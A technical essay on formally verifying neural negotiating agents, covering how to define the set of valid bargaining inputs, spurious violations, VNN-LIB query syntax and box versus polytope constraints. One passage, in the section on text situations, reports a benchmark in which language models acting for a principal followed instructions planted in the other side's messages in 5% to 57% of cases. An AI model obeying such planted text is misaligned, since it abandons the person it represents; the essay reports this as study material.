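# Defining "all bargaining situations" as the input domain when a neural negotiator is formally verified

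## What a verifier proves about a negotiating network

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof instead of testing to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a stated set. It began with networks that steer aircraft and other autonomous machines, but it isn't limited to them. A negotiating network, called the *policy*, also turns inputs into outputs. It receives numbers or tokens that describe the state of the talks and returns an offer or a reply. Its owner may want to prove that it will never cross a certain value, the *threshold*, such as a seller's lowest price.

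A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, needs someone to specify the set of inputs the proof should cover. The negotiating parties care about all bargaining situations. A *bargaining situation* consists of the facts a negotiator faces: the parties, the possible agreements, what each agreement is worth, what happens without one, and the talks so far. The proof's value to the parties depends on how well the specified set represents those situations. Nobody appears to have published a verification of a bargaining network over a specified set of inputs. The closest work covers auctions, text classifiers and image-based controllers, so any lessons for bargaining have to be inferred.

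### Why prove a price limit

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action, so that backing out would be impossible or leave it worse off. The commitment is credible when the other actors believe that the first will follow through.

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic account of why a negotiator would want this. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Announcing $16,000 as his limit achieves little if the seller knows he would pay more. But if he first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays above $16,000, the announcement becomes true, and the seller can only accept that price or lose the sale. An agent whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months has the same advantage.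 Both devices work only if the seller can see them. Otherwise, the limit is, in Schelling's words, "a needless surrender of flexibility".

Later bargaining theory made the bound negotiator a standard type. In *Searching for a Bargain*, Özyurt describes an "obstinate" seller who always asks his posted price and never accepts less. A threshold is a looser promise, since the seller may ask any price above it, but it is just as hard for the buyer to believe. *Optimal Selling Strategies* (1983) argues that a seller does better by committing to a firm price than by haggling in any form. It adds that sellers who can get away with it do best to claim their price is firm and then lower it when they would otherwise lose the sale, though a buyer who knows this will give the claim less weight.

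Software might make a seller's price limit more credible than a human seller's word can. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents could themselves serve as commitment devices, and they note that other parties can, in theory, read such an agent's code, although this transparency has yet to find practical applications. Today a buyer can usually get only a test record. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that a language model trained to sell to several buyers at once sold below cost in 0.0% of its test negotiations, and describes this as perfect adherence to the seller's cost floor. The record is impressive, but it covers only the negotiations in the test, and a buyer looking for a sequence of bids that breaks the limit can try others.

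A line of code in the surrounding software that raises any lower offer to the limit would also enforce the limit, with less work than a proof. But the buyer would have to trust the seller to leave that line in place. She could check a proof about the network itself with a verifier of her choice, though she would still need to confirm that the network in the proof is the one making the offers.

### The query and its answers

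Consider a seller's policy small enough to work through by hand:

f(b, p, t) = 0.6 − 0.3·max(0, p − b) − 0.8·max(0, t − 0.7)

Here b is the buyer's latest bid, p is the buyer's previous bid and t is the share of the available time that has elapsed. All three lie between 0 and 1. The output is the seller's asking price, on the same scale as the bids. The threshold is 0.4. The function max(0, z), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, is a standard component of the networks that verifiers handle, so the formula describes a neural network with two hidden neurons. The first neuron lowers the price when the latest bid is below the previous one. The second lowers it during the last 30% of the available time.

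The protocol (the rules of the talks) forbids the buyer to lower a bid. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that negotiate, similarly instructs its buyer never to lower an offer from one round to the next.

Write x for the input (b, p, t), X for the set of inputs that the verifier has to cover, or *verified set*, and r for the threshold. The query is then:

for every x in X, f(x) ≥ r.

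The condition that x belongs to X is the precondition, and the condition on the output is the postcondition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))". It illustrates this with ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, in which a network receives five measurements of the position and motion of two aircraft and issues a turn advisory. One property is that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". The precondition becomes a range for each of the five measurements.

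A verifier tests such a claim by searching for a counterexample. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as deciding whether some input in the permitted set leads to an output in a forbidden set. For the seller, the forbidden outputs are prices below 0.4. If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable and the claim is false. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the claim is proved.

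In practice, a verifier can prove the claim, report a violation with a counterexample, or return "unknown". For the seller, a counterexample would be a particular pair of bids and a time at which the price drops below 0.4. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" however long it runs. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a complete verifier always reaches one of the two definite answers eventually. This can take a long time, since the problem is NP-complete even in simple cases and, according to Elboher and colleagues, the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

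The annual competition for these tools gives some idea of the practical difference. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which can keep splitting a problem into easier parts, settled 3,164 of them within the time limits. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal and incomplete tool, settled 1,551. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Simple methods can often find a violation, but proving that there is none is harder, and a seller with a price limit needs that proof.

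The two definite answers also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. A report that no counterexample exists can't be checked this way, and verifiers do contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a right one. Even so, Ladner and colleagues count 94 results from one established tool, NeuralSAT, that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample, and one from the winner. Some verifiers can now produce a proof that an independent program can check, though this means large files and slower runs. The organisers hope to require such proofs in the longer term. A buyer who did not choose the verifier would have good reason to ask for such a proof.

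### Valid inputs and the verified set

So far X has been whatever the person writing the query chose. Relating X to bargaining also requires the *encoding*, the rule that turns a bargaining situation into the numbers or tokens the policy receives. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a specification language for networks inside larger programs. It separates the "semantically meaningful" problem space, in which people think, from the "semantically uninterpretable" space of network inputs, in which verifiers work.

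Let V, the *valid inputs*, be the set of inputs that encode a real bargaining situation. In the example, an input with b smaller than p is not in V, because the protocol rules out the bids it describes. The seller would like to claim that f(x) ≥ r for every x in V, but the verifier examines X.

Suppose the verifier proves that f meets the threshold on every input in X. If X contains all of V, the set of valid inputs, the claim about real situations follows. If X leaves out some valid input v, the proof doesn't establish whether f(v) meets the threshold. Such *omitted situations* leave the claim unproved, though not necessarily false. X may also contain *excess inputs*, which encode no real situation. These do no harm to a successful proof and only make the theorem stronger than it needed to be.

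Now suppose the verifier finds an x in X with f(x) below r. If x is in V, the policy breaks its limit in a real situation, and the claim is refuted whatever else is wrong with X. If x is not in V, the network does produce the low price, but on an input that no negotiation could generate. This *spurious violation* leaves the claim about real situations undecided, because the verifier stops at the counterexample without proving the claim for the rest of X. The user then has to redraw X to exclude that input and run the verifier again.

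Widening X makes a proof more likely to cover every real situation, but it also makes a counterexample more likely to be an input that could never occur. If X equals V, both proofs and counterexamples apply to real situations. An author who cannot achieve that might prefer to make X too wide. For a price limit this seems right, provided that the policy also behaves well on impossible inputs, which ordinary training does not ensure.

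A result of "violated" doesn't show whether the policy breaks its limit on almost every input or only in a few rare cases. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes methods that measure the share of the input region where violations occur, but this doesn't remove the difficulty, because the share is measured over X. If most of X encodes nothing real, a policy could break its limit on half of X and on none of V, or on a tiny part of X that contains the last minutes of every real negotiation.

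The input sets used in practice tend to be both too wide and too narrow. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will meet in operation, which are usually a small part of the input space, but they concede that in most cases these inputs cannot be precisely defined. The common substitute is a small region around each training example. These regions include altered inputs that may correspond to nothing real, and they miss every real input that resembles no training example. The benchmarks in the 2026 competition show both faults. The proposal for one, on electrical power grids, acknowledges that the way it changes the input "does not exactly match physical laws". The proposal for another, on safety certificates for control systems, notes that most existing benchmarks examine only small neighbourhoods of data points or a part of the possible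 states.

The same can easily happen to the seller. Suppose all bids in past sales fell between 0.2 and 0.8, and the query lets b and p vary independently between those limits. The resulting set includes falling bids, which the protocol forbids, and excludes an opening bid of 0.1, which the protocol allows.

V also differs from the set that Cordeiro and colleagues have in mind. Their set contains the inputs the network will actually encounter, while V contains every input it could encounter under the rules. The difference may be small for a camera on a car. In a negotiation, however, the other party chooses some of the inputs, and she might try a strange but legal bid if she doubted the limit.

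### Two kinds of false alarm

The verification literature usually uses "spurious" in a different sense, for an apparent violation that comes from the verifier's approximation. Many verifiers save time by computing a region that is guaranteed to contain every output of the network but may be larger than necessary. If the whole region is above the threshold, so are all the outputs. If part of the region falls below, either some output is really below the threshold or the region extends there only because it is too large.

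Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) work through a small example in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Their network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output plus 2.5 should never be negative. The verifier's first, approximate pass gives a margin of −2.1, which suggests a violation, but running the network on the suspect input shows none. The verifier therefore splits the problem by whether the value entering one ReLU is positive or negative, and bounds each half separately. Each half is closer to linear, so the bounds tighten. After further splits, some parts pass and one yields a counterexample, which running the network confirms.

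More computation removes this kind of false alarm, but not the spurious violations that matter for bargaining, where the network does produce the reported output but the input isn't a valid bargaining situation. Running the network on the counterexample confirms the violation, and even a perfect verifier would report it, so avoiding it requires a better definition of X.

Experiments with images show what these violations look like. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested a classifier of handwritten digits for a property that was supposed to hold over all possible inputs. The counterexamples were often random noise, which the paper called "arguably of little value". They became more meaningful once the query also required inputs to resemble the training data, as measured by a second network. Invalid inputs are harder to spot in a negotiation, because three numbers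 between 0 and 1 do not look wrong at a glance the way a noisy image does. To dismiss a falling bid, someone reading a counterexample for the seller would have to know the protocol and think to apply it.

### What the query language settles

Since May 2026, people who write verification queries have had a language with a precise meaning. Most verifiers accept problems in the VNN-LIB format. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give this format a formal grammar, a type system and a mathematical semantics, which they have also written out in the theorem prover Agda. The first version had none of these, and tools had come to accept incompatible variants of it. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition already came with a version in the new language.

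A query declares the network's inputs and outputs and then lists assertions about them. For the seller, with b, p, t and offer standing in for the indexed entries that the syntax requires, the assertions would be:

```
(assert (>= b 0.0))
(assert (<= b 1.0))
(assert (>= p 0.0))
(assert (<= p 1.0))
(assert (>= t 0.0))
(assert (<= t 1.0))
(assert (>= b p))
(assert (< offer 0.4))
```

The second-to-last line expresses the protocol, and the last line describes the violation because the verifier searches for a counterexample. The query is satisfiable if some input makes all eight assertions true together, and unsatisfiable otherwise. The query must also declare the type of the numbers. Choosing "real" lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although in use it will run on rounded ones, and Roy and colleagues state explicitly that the answer may then be unsound.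 For a price limit, the risk is presumably confined to offers very close to the limit, but a threshold is specifically a claim about those offers.

The grammar, types and semantics should ensure that two competent tools agree on what the query means, but they don't ensure that it is the right query. If an author deletes the line that expresses the protocol, the query is still well formed and has a definite answer, but to a different question. The syntax doesn't distinguish the assertions that define X from the one that defines the violation. An author could also mistakenly add a line requiring b to be less than p. No input can satisfy both that line and the protocol, so the query would be unsatisfiable for any network, and the verifier would correctly report that the threshold holds over an empty set.

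Higher-level languages make such slips easier to notice because they let the author name a condition and reuse it, but the author still has to define the condition. Cordeiro and colleagues print a specification for handwritten digits with a test called "validImage" that checks only whether every pixel lies between 0 and 1, so random noise passes.

The competition likewise gives full credit for a counterexample inside X, whether or not the application could ever produce that input. Until this year the organisers also accepted counterexamples that met the specification within a small tolerance. They have now withdrawn the tolerance for inputs, so a point just outside X no longer earns credit. Their reason is that the tolerance could enlarge the input set and turn a true claim into a false one.

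## What counts as a bargaining situation

Writing a query about all bargaining situations requires first deciding what can differ between them. Economists have worked on this since 1950, but their definition is too large for any network's input. Researchers who build negotiating software have a smaller definition that fits only because it leaves a good deal out.

### Nash's payoff sets

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes a bargaining situation as one in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. Nash assumes that both are highly rational and equally skilled, and that each fully knows the other's tastes. He then replaces every possible agreement with a pair of numbers, its utility to each party. Utility is a scale of preference on which the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes.

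On a graph, these pairs form a set S, which Nash requires to be compact and convex. A compact set has a finite extent and includes its edge, so a best point always exists. In a convex set, the straight line between any two points stays inside the set. Payoff sets have this property because the parties can toss a weighted coin to choose between two agreements. The disagreement point d represents what each party gets without cooperation, and Nash sets it to zero on both scales. A bargaining problem in this sense is the pair (S, d). If a seller's lowest price leaves her exactly as well off as no sale, the claim that she never goes below it means that her utility never falls below zero.

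Nash's example has Bill and Jack bartering nine objects without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, while Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each object has a utility for each of them, so 18 numbers describe the whole situation. Any object can stay or change hands, which allows 512 swaps. If lotteries over these swaps are included, the possible payoffs fill a polygon with 12 corners. Nash's solution is the point where the product of the two gains is largest. There, Bill gives up everything but the box and receives everything but the hat, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

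Eighteen numbers are enough only because there are nine objects and their utilities are additive. In general, a convex set can have any number of corners, or a smooth edge with none, and each corner can move a little without the others. *The hyperspace of k-dimensional closed convex sets* (Escobedo-Bustamante and Jonard-Pérez, 2024) cites a theorem that, for any compact convex region of two or more dimensions, the family of all its compact convex subsets has the same topological structure as the Hilbert cube, which is the product of infinitely many intervals. Nash also requires that S contain the disagreement point and offer both parties a gain, but polygons with arbitrarily many movable corners can still meet these conditions.

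A network's input has a fixed number of coordinates, say n. Some payoff sets are polygons that take n + 1 independent numbers to describe, and any continuous rule that reduces those numbers to n will give two different polygons the same input. A discontinuous rule, such as interleaving digits, could keep the polygons distinct, but then a tiny change in the situation could change the input a lot, and a network would be very unlikely to learn from it.

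Any usable encoding therefore excludes some bargaining situations or gives some of them the same input. When two situations share an input, the policy makes the same offer in both, so a proof for that input covers both if the seller's lowest acceptable price is also the same. If that price depends on something the encoding omits, the proof may use the wrong price.

### Turns, time and private information

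Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model adds the exchange of offers that Nash's model leaves out. Two players divide a pie of size one. One proposes a split, the other accepts or rejects it, and after a rejection they swap roles. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the pie by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Rubinstein proved that if both players know all this and act rationally at every point, only one outcome is possible. They agree at once, and if they share the same δ, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the pie, or about 53% when δ is 0.9.

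A situation now also includes whose turn it is, the discount factors, and the history of offers and refusals. Without a deadline, the history can grow indefinitely, so it too can exceed any fixed-length input. In Rubinstein's equilibrium, each player demands the same share on every turn, regardless of the history. A trained network's offers may depend on the history. The three-input seller's policy, for example, lowers its price when a bid falls, so a proof about it has to cover histories, or at least the part of them that reaches the network.

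*Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* points out that both models leave out any relationship between the parties apart from the bargain, and that payoffs depend only on the agreement. It studies bargainers who also play a game with each other while they disagree, so a fixed pair of numbers no longer describes what happens without agreement. A firm and a union in a pay dispute are in roughly this position, because a strike or a go-slow changes what each side gets in the meantime.

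Both models also assume that each side knows what the other wants. Without that assumption, each party has a *type*, its private facts, such as the most a buyer would pay. The other party has a belief, a probability distribution over the possible types. *Bargaining With Two-Sided Incomplete Information* analyses alternating offers with no time limit in which neither side knows the other's type and a profitable deal may not exist. An offer can then reveal something about the party making it, so beliefs change during the talks. If the buyer's limit could lie anywhere in a range, the seller's belief is a curve, which no fixed list of numbers can fully capture.

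Types and beliefs complicate the theory more than they complicate verification. The buyer's type is part of the situation, but the seller's policy never receives it, so situations that differ only in the buyer's type share an input and one proof covers them all. A belief matters to the verifier only if the designer has the software compute one and feed it to the network. In that case, whoever writes the query also has to work out which beliefs a real history could produce.

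### What payoffs leave out

In the 1980s the economist John Roemer objected to a more basic step in Nash's model, replacing agreements with payoffs. Economists call the assumption that only payoffs matter *welfarism*. To show how much information this discards, de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, constructs five problems with the same payoff set. In one, two risk-neutral people share up to $4. In another, the first person can earn up to $16 and the second up to $4, but each dollar adds only a quarter of a unit to the first person's utility. Two more problems use the same sums with different attitudes to risk, and in the last the parties divide four apples and four bananas. Nash's theory must assign the same utilities in all five.

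An agreement worth 2 units of utility to each side gives the first person $2 in the first problem and $8 in the second. A policy that receives only utility payoffs can't distinguish these cases, so a proof over its inputs can't establish a price limit in dollars unless the author adds a rule for converting utility into money.

*Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (1990) proves a formal version of the objection. It describes a situation by the two utility functions, the lotteries available over a fixed list of alternatives, and the lottery that applies if talks fail. It restates Nash's axioms, the conditions from which he derived his solution, for such situations and finds that they hardly restrict the outcome. For any finite number of situations and any choice of an efficient outcome for each, some continuous rule satisfies all the axioms and produces exactly those outcomes, as long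 as the choices don't directly contradict an axiom.

De Clippel's defence of Nash keeps the fuller description and adds the condition that the outcome should not depend on how the parties rank options they couldn't agree on anyway. Nash's axioms then single out his solution again, and the sufficiency of payoffs follows from the argument instead of being assumed. De Clippel's later paper, *On the redundancy of the implicit welfarist axiom in bargaining theory* (2015), extends the result to some preferences that break the usual rules for valuing gambles.

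This defence concerns what a reasonable settlement should depend on, not what a trained network's offers do depend on, and people don't seem to bargain over utilities alone. Navarro and Veszteg (2025), in *On welfarism and scale invariance*, ran experiments that varied the bargaining problem and what the parties knew about each other. Moving the zero point of the utility scale generally didn't change the outcomes, but changing its units did. The results supported both standard assumptions only when the relevant information was private. A negotiator trained on human talks might well pick up the same sensitivity to units, so it seems safer to count the terms of the deal as part of the situation, along with the payoffs.

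### A version that fits in a computer

Negotiating software usually describes the terms under negotiation. Sengupta, Mohammad and Nakadai (2021) set out the standard format in *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies*. A domain consists of issues, such as price, delivery date and warranty, and an agreement assigns one value to each. Every party has a private utility function over the possible agreements and a reservation value, the utility it receives if there is no deal. Under their protocol, the parties take turns making an offer, accepting one or walking away, up to a deadline set in rounds or clock time.

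The utility function is most often additive. A party gives each issue a weight, with the weights summing to one, and gives each option a score between 0 and 1. To get an agreement's utility, multiply each issue's weight by the score of the option agreed on, then add the results. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this form does not hold when items are worth more together than separately, as often happens in auctions of several items.

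Suppose there are three issues with four options each, and ten rounds in which each side makes one offer. A common way to encode a choice among four options is to use four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. An offer then takes 12 numbers, and a policy that received its owner's preferences and the full history would need the following input:

| Part of the situation | Numbers |
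|---|---|
| Weights of the three issues | 3 |
| Scores of the options (3 × 4) | 12 |
| Reservation value | 1 |
| Share of time elapsed | 1 |
| Offers (20 × 12) | 240 |
| Total | 257 |

There are 64 possible agreements, so describing a party's preferences would take 64 numbers instead of 15 if they were not additive. The number of histories is finite, but there are 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible sequences of 20 offers, far too many to test one by one.

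The input format fixes the number of issues, options and rounds, which Nash left open. A fourth issue, a fifth option or an eleventh round would make the input longer and require a different network. A proof about one network could therefore cover, at most, all situations that fit its input format.

### What neural negotiators receive

The bargaining networks in these studies take far fewer than 257 numbers. Sengupta and colleagues' network takes seven: the share of time elapsed and the agent's utility for each side's last three offers. They used utilities instead of the offers so that one network could work in many domains, whatever the issues were. As a result, a cheap deal with fast delivery and an expensive one with slow delivery can give the network identical inputs. The inputs also leave out offers from more than three rounds back.

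The valid sets of seven numbers depend on how widely the author means "all". In a single domain with 64 agreements and fixed preferences, an offer can have at most 64 different utilities, so almost every value between 0 and 1 corresponds to no offer. If the claim covers every possible domain, nearly any value is the utility of some agreement in one of them, so the valid inputs fill much more of the space and form a simpler set.

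Three of the seven numbers come from the policy's own earlier offers. If the policy has kept to its threshold, none of those offers can be below it. An author could therefore leave histories with below-threshold offers out of the query, provided that a separate check covers the opening offer. If the first offer respects the threshold, and each later offer respects it whenever all the earlier ones did, then by induction every offer respects it.

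The encoding also drops the list of available agreements, which can lead to an offer below the reservation value. The network outputs only a target utility above the reservation value, and a simple search then picks the agreement with the utility closest to that target. With a reservation value of 0.50, a target of 0.51 and two available agreements worth 0.49 and 0.60, the search would pick the one worth 0.49. A proof about the network's output alone would not rule this out, so the claim has to cover the search and the list of agreements too.

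Chang made the situation narrower still. His three-issue agent receives only the opponent's current offer on each issue and the time step. The agent's weights (1, 2 and 3), the deadline of 20 rounds and the reserve price of zero are fixed, and the discount factor isn't an input either. The valid inputs are therefore easy to specify as three shares between 0 and 1 and a whole number of rounds up to 20. But a proof over them would apply only to a negotiator with those weights and that deadline, and a user who cared most about the first issue would need another network and another proof.

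### Situations in words

A language model receives its situation as text, which the designers of negotiation tests usually write from a structured core like the one above. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 252 situations in 18 domains, including refunds, medical bills and private sales, each under seven tactics by the other side. The model acts for a person, the principal. It reads a description of the task, the lowest value the principal will accept, a higher value above which the model needn't ask permission, and a mixture of harmless and confidential facts. It isn't shown the other side's limit. On each of up to ten turns, the model writes a message and chooses one structured action, such as proposing an amount, accepting or sharing a document.

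In 30% of the situations the principal tightens the limit on the third turn, so an agreement that satisfied the old limit may break the new one. A query with a single constant threshold can't express this, so the threshold has to depend on the input, and the input has to include the principal's latest instruction.

Four of the seven tactics use the same schedule of concessions as the cooperative version and differ only in what the other side writes. The situation is unchanged in Nash's terms, or in terms of issues and options, but the wording can greatly affect what a language model does. When the other side's message contained a planted instruction, such as to accept the offer, the 17 models that Liu tested followed it in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. The wording therefore has to count as part of the situation. Liu's benchmark includes only some of the possible wording, because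 the other side follows a script with a closed list of tactics, while a real opponent could write anything.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) defines the setting more abstractly. Each agent has a private valuation over a set of outcomes, one of which may be no deal. The agents exchange offers, counter-offers, acceptances, rejections and disclosures under rules about turns and when the talks end. The definition doesn't specify phrasing, which is part of its appeal, since software can check a structured message without interpreting it. When the models talked freely instead, a parser had to infer whether they had agreed, and its errors initially made free conversation look much less successful than it was. After an audit corrected those errors, the agreement rate for one of the two models was about 97% in free conversation, compared with 100% under the structured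 protocol.

### From inputs back to situations

An encoding turns a situation into an input, so it can be used to generate valid inputs one at a time. A verifier starts with a region of inputs, so verification also requires a way to identify the valid ones. A *meaning map* does this. It is a function m that sends each possible input either to the situation it encodes or to "none". The valid inputs V are those that m does not send to "none". If several situations share an input, m can return what they have in common, which is the part the policy can observe.

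For hand-built features the author can write this function down. With the 257 numbers above, m returns "none" unless the input meets these conditions:

- The weights are at least 0 and sum to one.
- The scores and the reservation value lie between 0 and 1.
- Each offer has exactly one 1 and three 0s for every issue, or consists entirely of 0s if nobody has made it yet.
- No empty offer comes before a filled one.
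- The elapsed time matches the number of offers so far.

If the protocol restricts which offers may follow earlier ones, as the ban on falling bids does, the author adds a condition for that. The whole check takes a few lines of code, and two people who run it will get the same answer for every input.

Writing the map can also expose flaws in the encoding. Sengupta and colleagues use a second network to classify the opponent's strategy from the utilities of its recent offers, and fill the input with zeros before the first offer arrives. A zero might therefore mean either no offer or a worthless one. Similarly, the encoding for the seller with three inputs doesn't specify the value of the previous bid p when the buyer has made only one bid. Forbidding falling bids isn't quite enough either, because it still allows the input (0.5, 0.4, 0), in which the buyer has made two bids before any time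 has passed.

There is no comparable set of conditions for text. Suppose a buyer writes, "I might manage 0.5 if you can deliver by Friday." This could be an offer, an offer with a condition, or a hint that a better one is coming, and people reading it in a real negotiation might disagree. Liu needed a rule for a much narrower question, whether a message reveals the principal's limit. The rule looks for the limit in the same sentence as words about limits or authority. After reading early test conversations, Liu added an exception for sentences that only repeat the other side's current offer, which the rule had wrongly counted as disclosures.

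Someone had to understand those sentences to see that the rule was wrong. The same would be true of any written test for whether a text describes a real bargaining situation, because the test has to be corrected against a reader's judgement. For text, the meaning map exists only in that judgement, so an author can't put it into a query as a precondition.

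## Boxes and polytopes over numeric features

If a policy receives hand-built numbers instead of text, its owner can write down which inputs are valid, but the verifier may not be able to use those conditions. Most verifiers work best when the input set is a *box*, which has separate lower and upper limits for each coordinate. A *polytope* is a set defined by linear inequalities, which can also relate coordinates to each other. The rule that bids never fall requires a polytope, and some rules can't be expressed as linear inequalities at all.

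### Why verifiers prefer boxes

To show that an output never falls below a limit, many verifiers first find a linear function that stays below the network's output throughout the input set. The minimum of that function over the set is a lower bound on the output. Over a box, finding this minimum takes very little computation because each coordinate can be set separately, to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if its coefficient is negative. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the box in two and tries again on each half. The halves are also boxes, and a graphics processor can handle many of them at once.

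Over a polytope, the value of one coordinate affects which values the others can take, so the same step requires a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Small linear programs are quick to solve but harder to run in parallel on a graphics processor. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fit-LRP* that leading verifiers typically assume a box, although the smallest box around a slanted region can be arbitrarily larger than the region.

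In one example, the verifier has to prove that a certain function stays below zero to show that a spacecraft approaching a dock keeps to its speed limit. The permitted positions form an octagon with the dock cut out of it. Over the smallest box around this region, one of the linear upper bounds on the function reaches 23.1, at a corner outside the octagon. Over the region itself, the same bound never exceeds −0.82, which proves that part of the claim.

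### What the box lets in

If the seller's query only restricts each input to between 0 and 1, the lowest offer is 0.06, at b = 0, p = 1 and t = 1. The drop in the bid takes 0.3 off the starting price of 0.6, and the approaching deadline takes off another 0.24. No buyer can produce this input, because the protocol forbids a bid of 0 after a bid of 1.

Adding b ≥ p removes the discount for falling bids. The lowest offer rises to 0.36, at t = 1, still below the 0.4 threshold. This violation is real, because any buyer who waits until more than 95% of the time has passed and then repeats or raises the previous bid gets an offer below the seller's limit. Both queries return "violated", but only the one with the protocol constraint is sure to expose this flaw. Violations fill about 15% of the full box, and falling bids make up roughly five-sixths of that volume.

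Suppose the owner retrains the policy, and the coefficient of the deadline term drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The lowest offer on a valid input is now 0.42, so the policy stays within its limit. But the lowest offer over the full box is 0.12, so the verifier still reports a violation. In this tiny network, the owner could delete the neuron that responds to falling bids, since it never activates in a real negotiation. A larger network is unlikely to have such an obvious part to delete.

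Longer histories make the mismatch worse. If a policy receives the last k bids, there are k! ways to order k different numbers, and by symmetry each order takes up an equal share of the unit box. The bids never fall in only one of those orders, so legal histories fill 1/k! of the box. That is 1/2 for two bids, 1/6 for three, and 1/3,628,800 for ten. With ten bids, testing the policy on random points from the box would take millions of tries on average to hit one legal history.

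A proof over the whole box is still possible if the policy also keeps to its limit on the excess inputs, but a policy trained only on legal histories was never trained to do so on the other 3,628,799 parts.

Whole numbers and categories fill no volume at all. Chang's negotiator receives the number of the current round, up to 20, and a box from 0 to 20 also contains round 7.5. If a category has one number per option, as in the earlier encoding, a box allows several 1s, or a half for each of two options. Consider a policy that receives two such numbers, x for fast delivery and y for slow, and asks for

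0.1 + 0.5·max(0, x − y) + 0.5·max(0, y − x).

The price is 0.6 for either kind of delivery. For half of each, it is 0.1.

In the 257-number encoding, 240 numbers describe the offers so far. Even if each of these could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2²⁴⁰ ways to fill them in, of which 2¹²⁰, or about one in 10³⁶, describe a complete history of 20 offers.

### Linear constraints

Linear constraints can express the order of the bids and the rule that preference weights sum to one. For example, requiring that ten successive bids never decrease takes nine inequalities. These conditions are easy to write in VNN-LIB 2.0, the query language that Roy and colleagues formalised, because it allows comparisons between sums of input entries, but the verifier must also use them effectively.

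The competition winner α,β-CROWN has a component called Clip-and-Verify for handling extra linear constraints. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, it can account for one such constraint exactly, but it handles several one at a time, which gives a valid but looser bound. In its developers' tests, it removed up to 96% of the subproblems the verifier would otherwise have examined.

Fit-LRP adds an exact calculation at the last step. The verifier computes its linear bound over a box as usual, then solves a linear program to find the worst value of that bound within the part of the box that satisfies the constraints. If no part does, it discards the box. If the worst value is good enough to prove the property, the box is verified. Otherwise the verifier runs the network at the worst point, which always satisfies the constraints, and either reports a true counterexample or splits the box again.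 On the hardest region in its tests, this reduced the number of splits by a factor of 47, and it cut the longest verification time by a factor of 15.

A verifier that can use only boxes has to approximate a slanted edge with a staircase. For the retrained seller's policy, a square with sides of 1/15 on the line b = p contains falls of at most 1/15, which lower the price by at most 0.02. The policy's margin is exactly 0.02, so 15 such squares along the line would be enough. But at the same grid size, the legal histories of ten bids would fill almost two million boxes. If the policy had no margin, no grid would be fine enough, because every box on the line would contain a fall that broke the limit. Yarbrough and colleagues warn that splitting boxes along slanted constraints may never terminate for this kind of reason.

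### Whole numbers and categories

No set of linear inequalities can exclude the half-and-half delivery. A polytope that contains two points also contains the line between them, so one that includes fast and slow delivery includes every mixture. The author can instead describe the valid inputs as a union, a list of sets of which the input must belong to at least one:

```
(assert (or (and (== x 1.0) (== y 0.0))
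            (and (== x 0.0) (== y 1.0))))
```

Fit-LRP handles a union of polytopes by solving a linear program for each one and keeping the worst result. Cutting the dock out of the octagon took four polytopes. Encoding the bargaining round, numbered up to 20, would take about 20, which is manageable, but listing every history of 20 offers would take 2¹²⁰ polytopes.

With integer variables, the author does not have to list every combination of options. In a mixed-integer program, some variables can take any value in a range and others only whole values, so the author can require each option's number to be 0 or 1 and the numbers for each issue to sum to one. The solver still has to search the combinations, though it can often rule out large groups of them together.

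VNN-LIB 2.0 has integer types, but they are of limited use here. A query can use them only if the network itself accepts integers. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, so a query can't relate a whole number of rounds to a decimal share of elapsed time. A query that treats the network as a function on exact real numbers can use only the type "real". In most cases, whoever writes the query would have to list the permitted values, as above, or build the condition into the network.

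SAT ReLU, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, uses the last approach. Ladner and colleagues describe how it turns logical formulas into networks whose inputs should all be 0 or 1. Each input can take any value from 0 to 1, but part of the network computes a second output that is positive whenever an input isn't a whole number, and the query requires that output to be at most zero. This takes two extra hidden neurons per input. Such queries can be very hard, since the formulas come from 3-SAT, a standard problem with no known method that is fast in every case.

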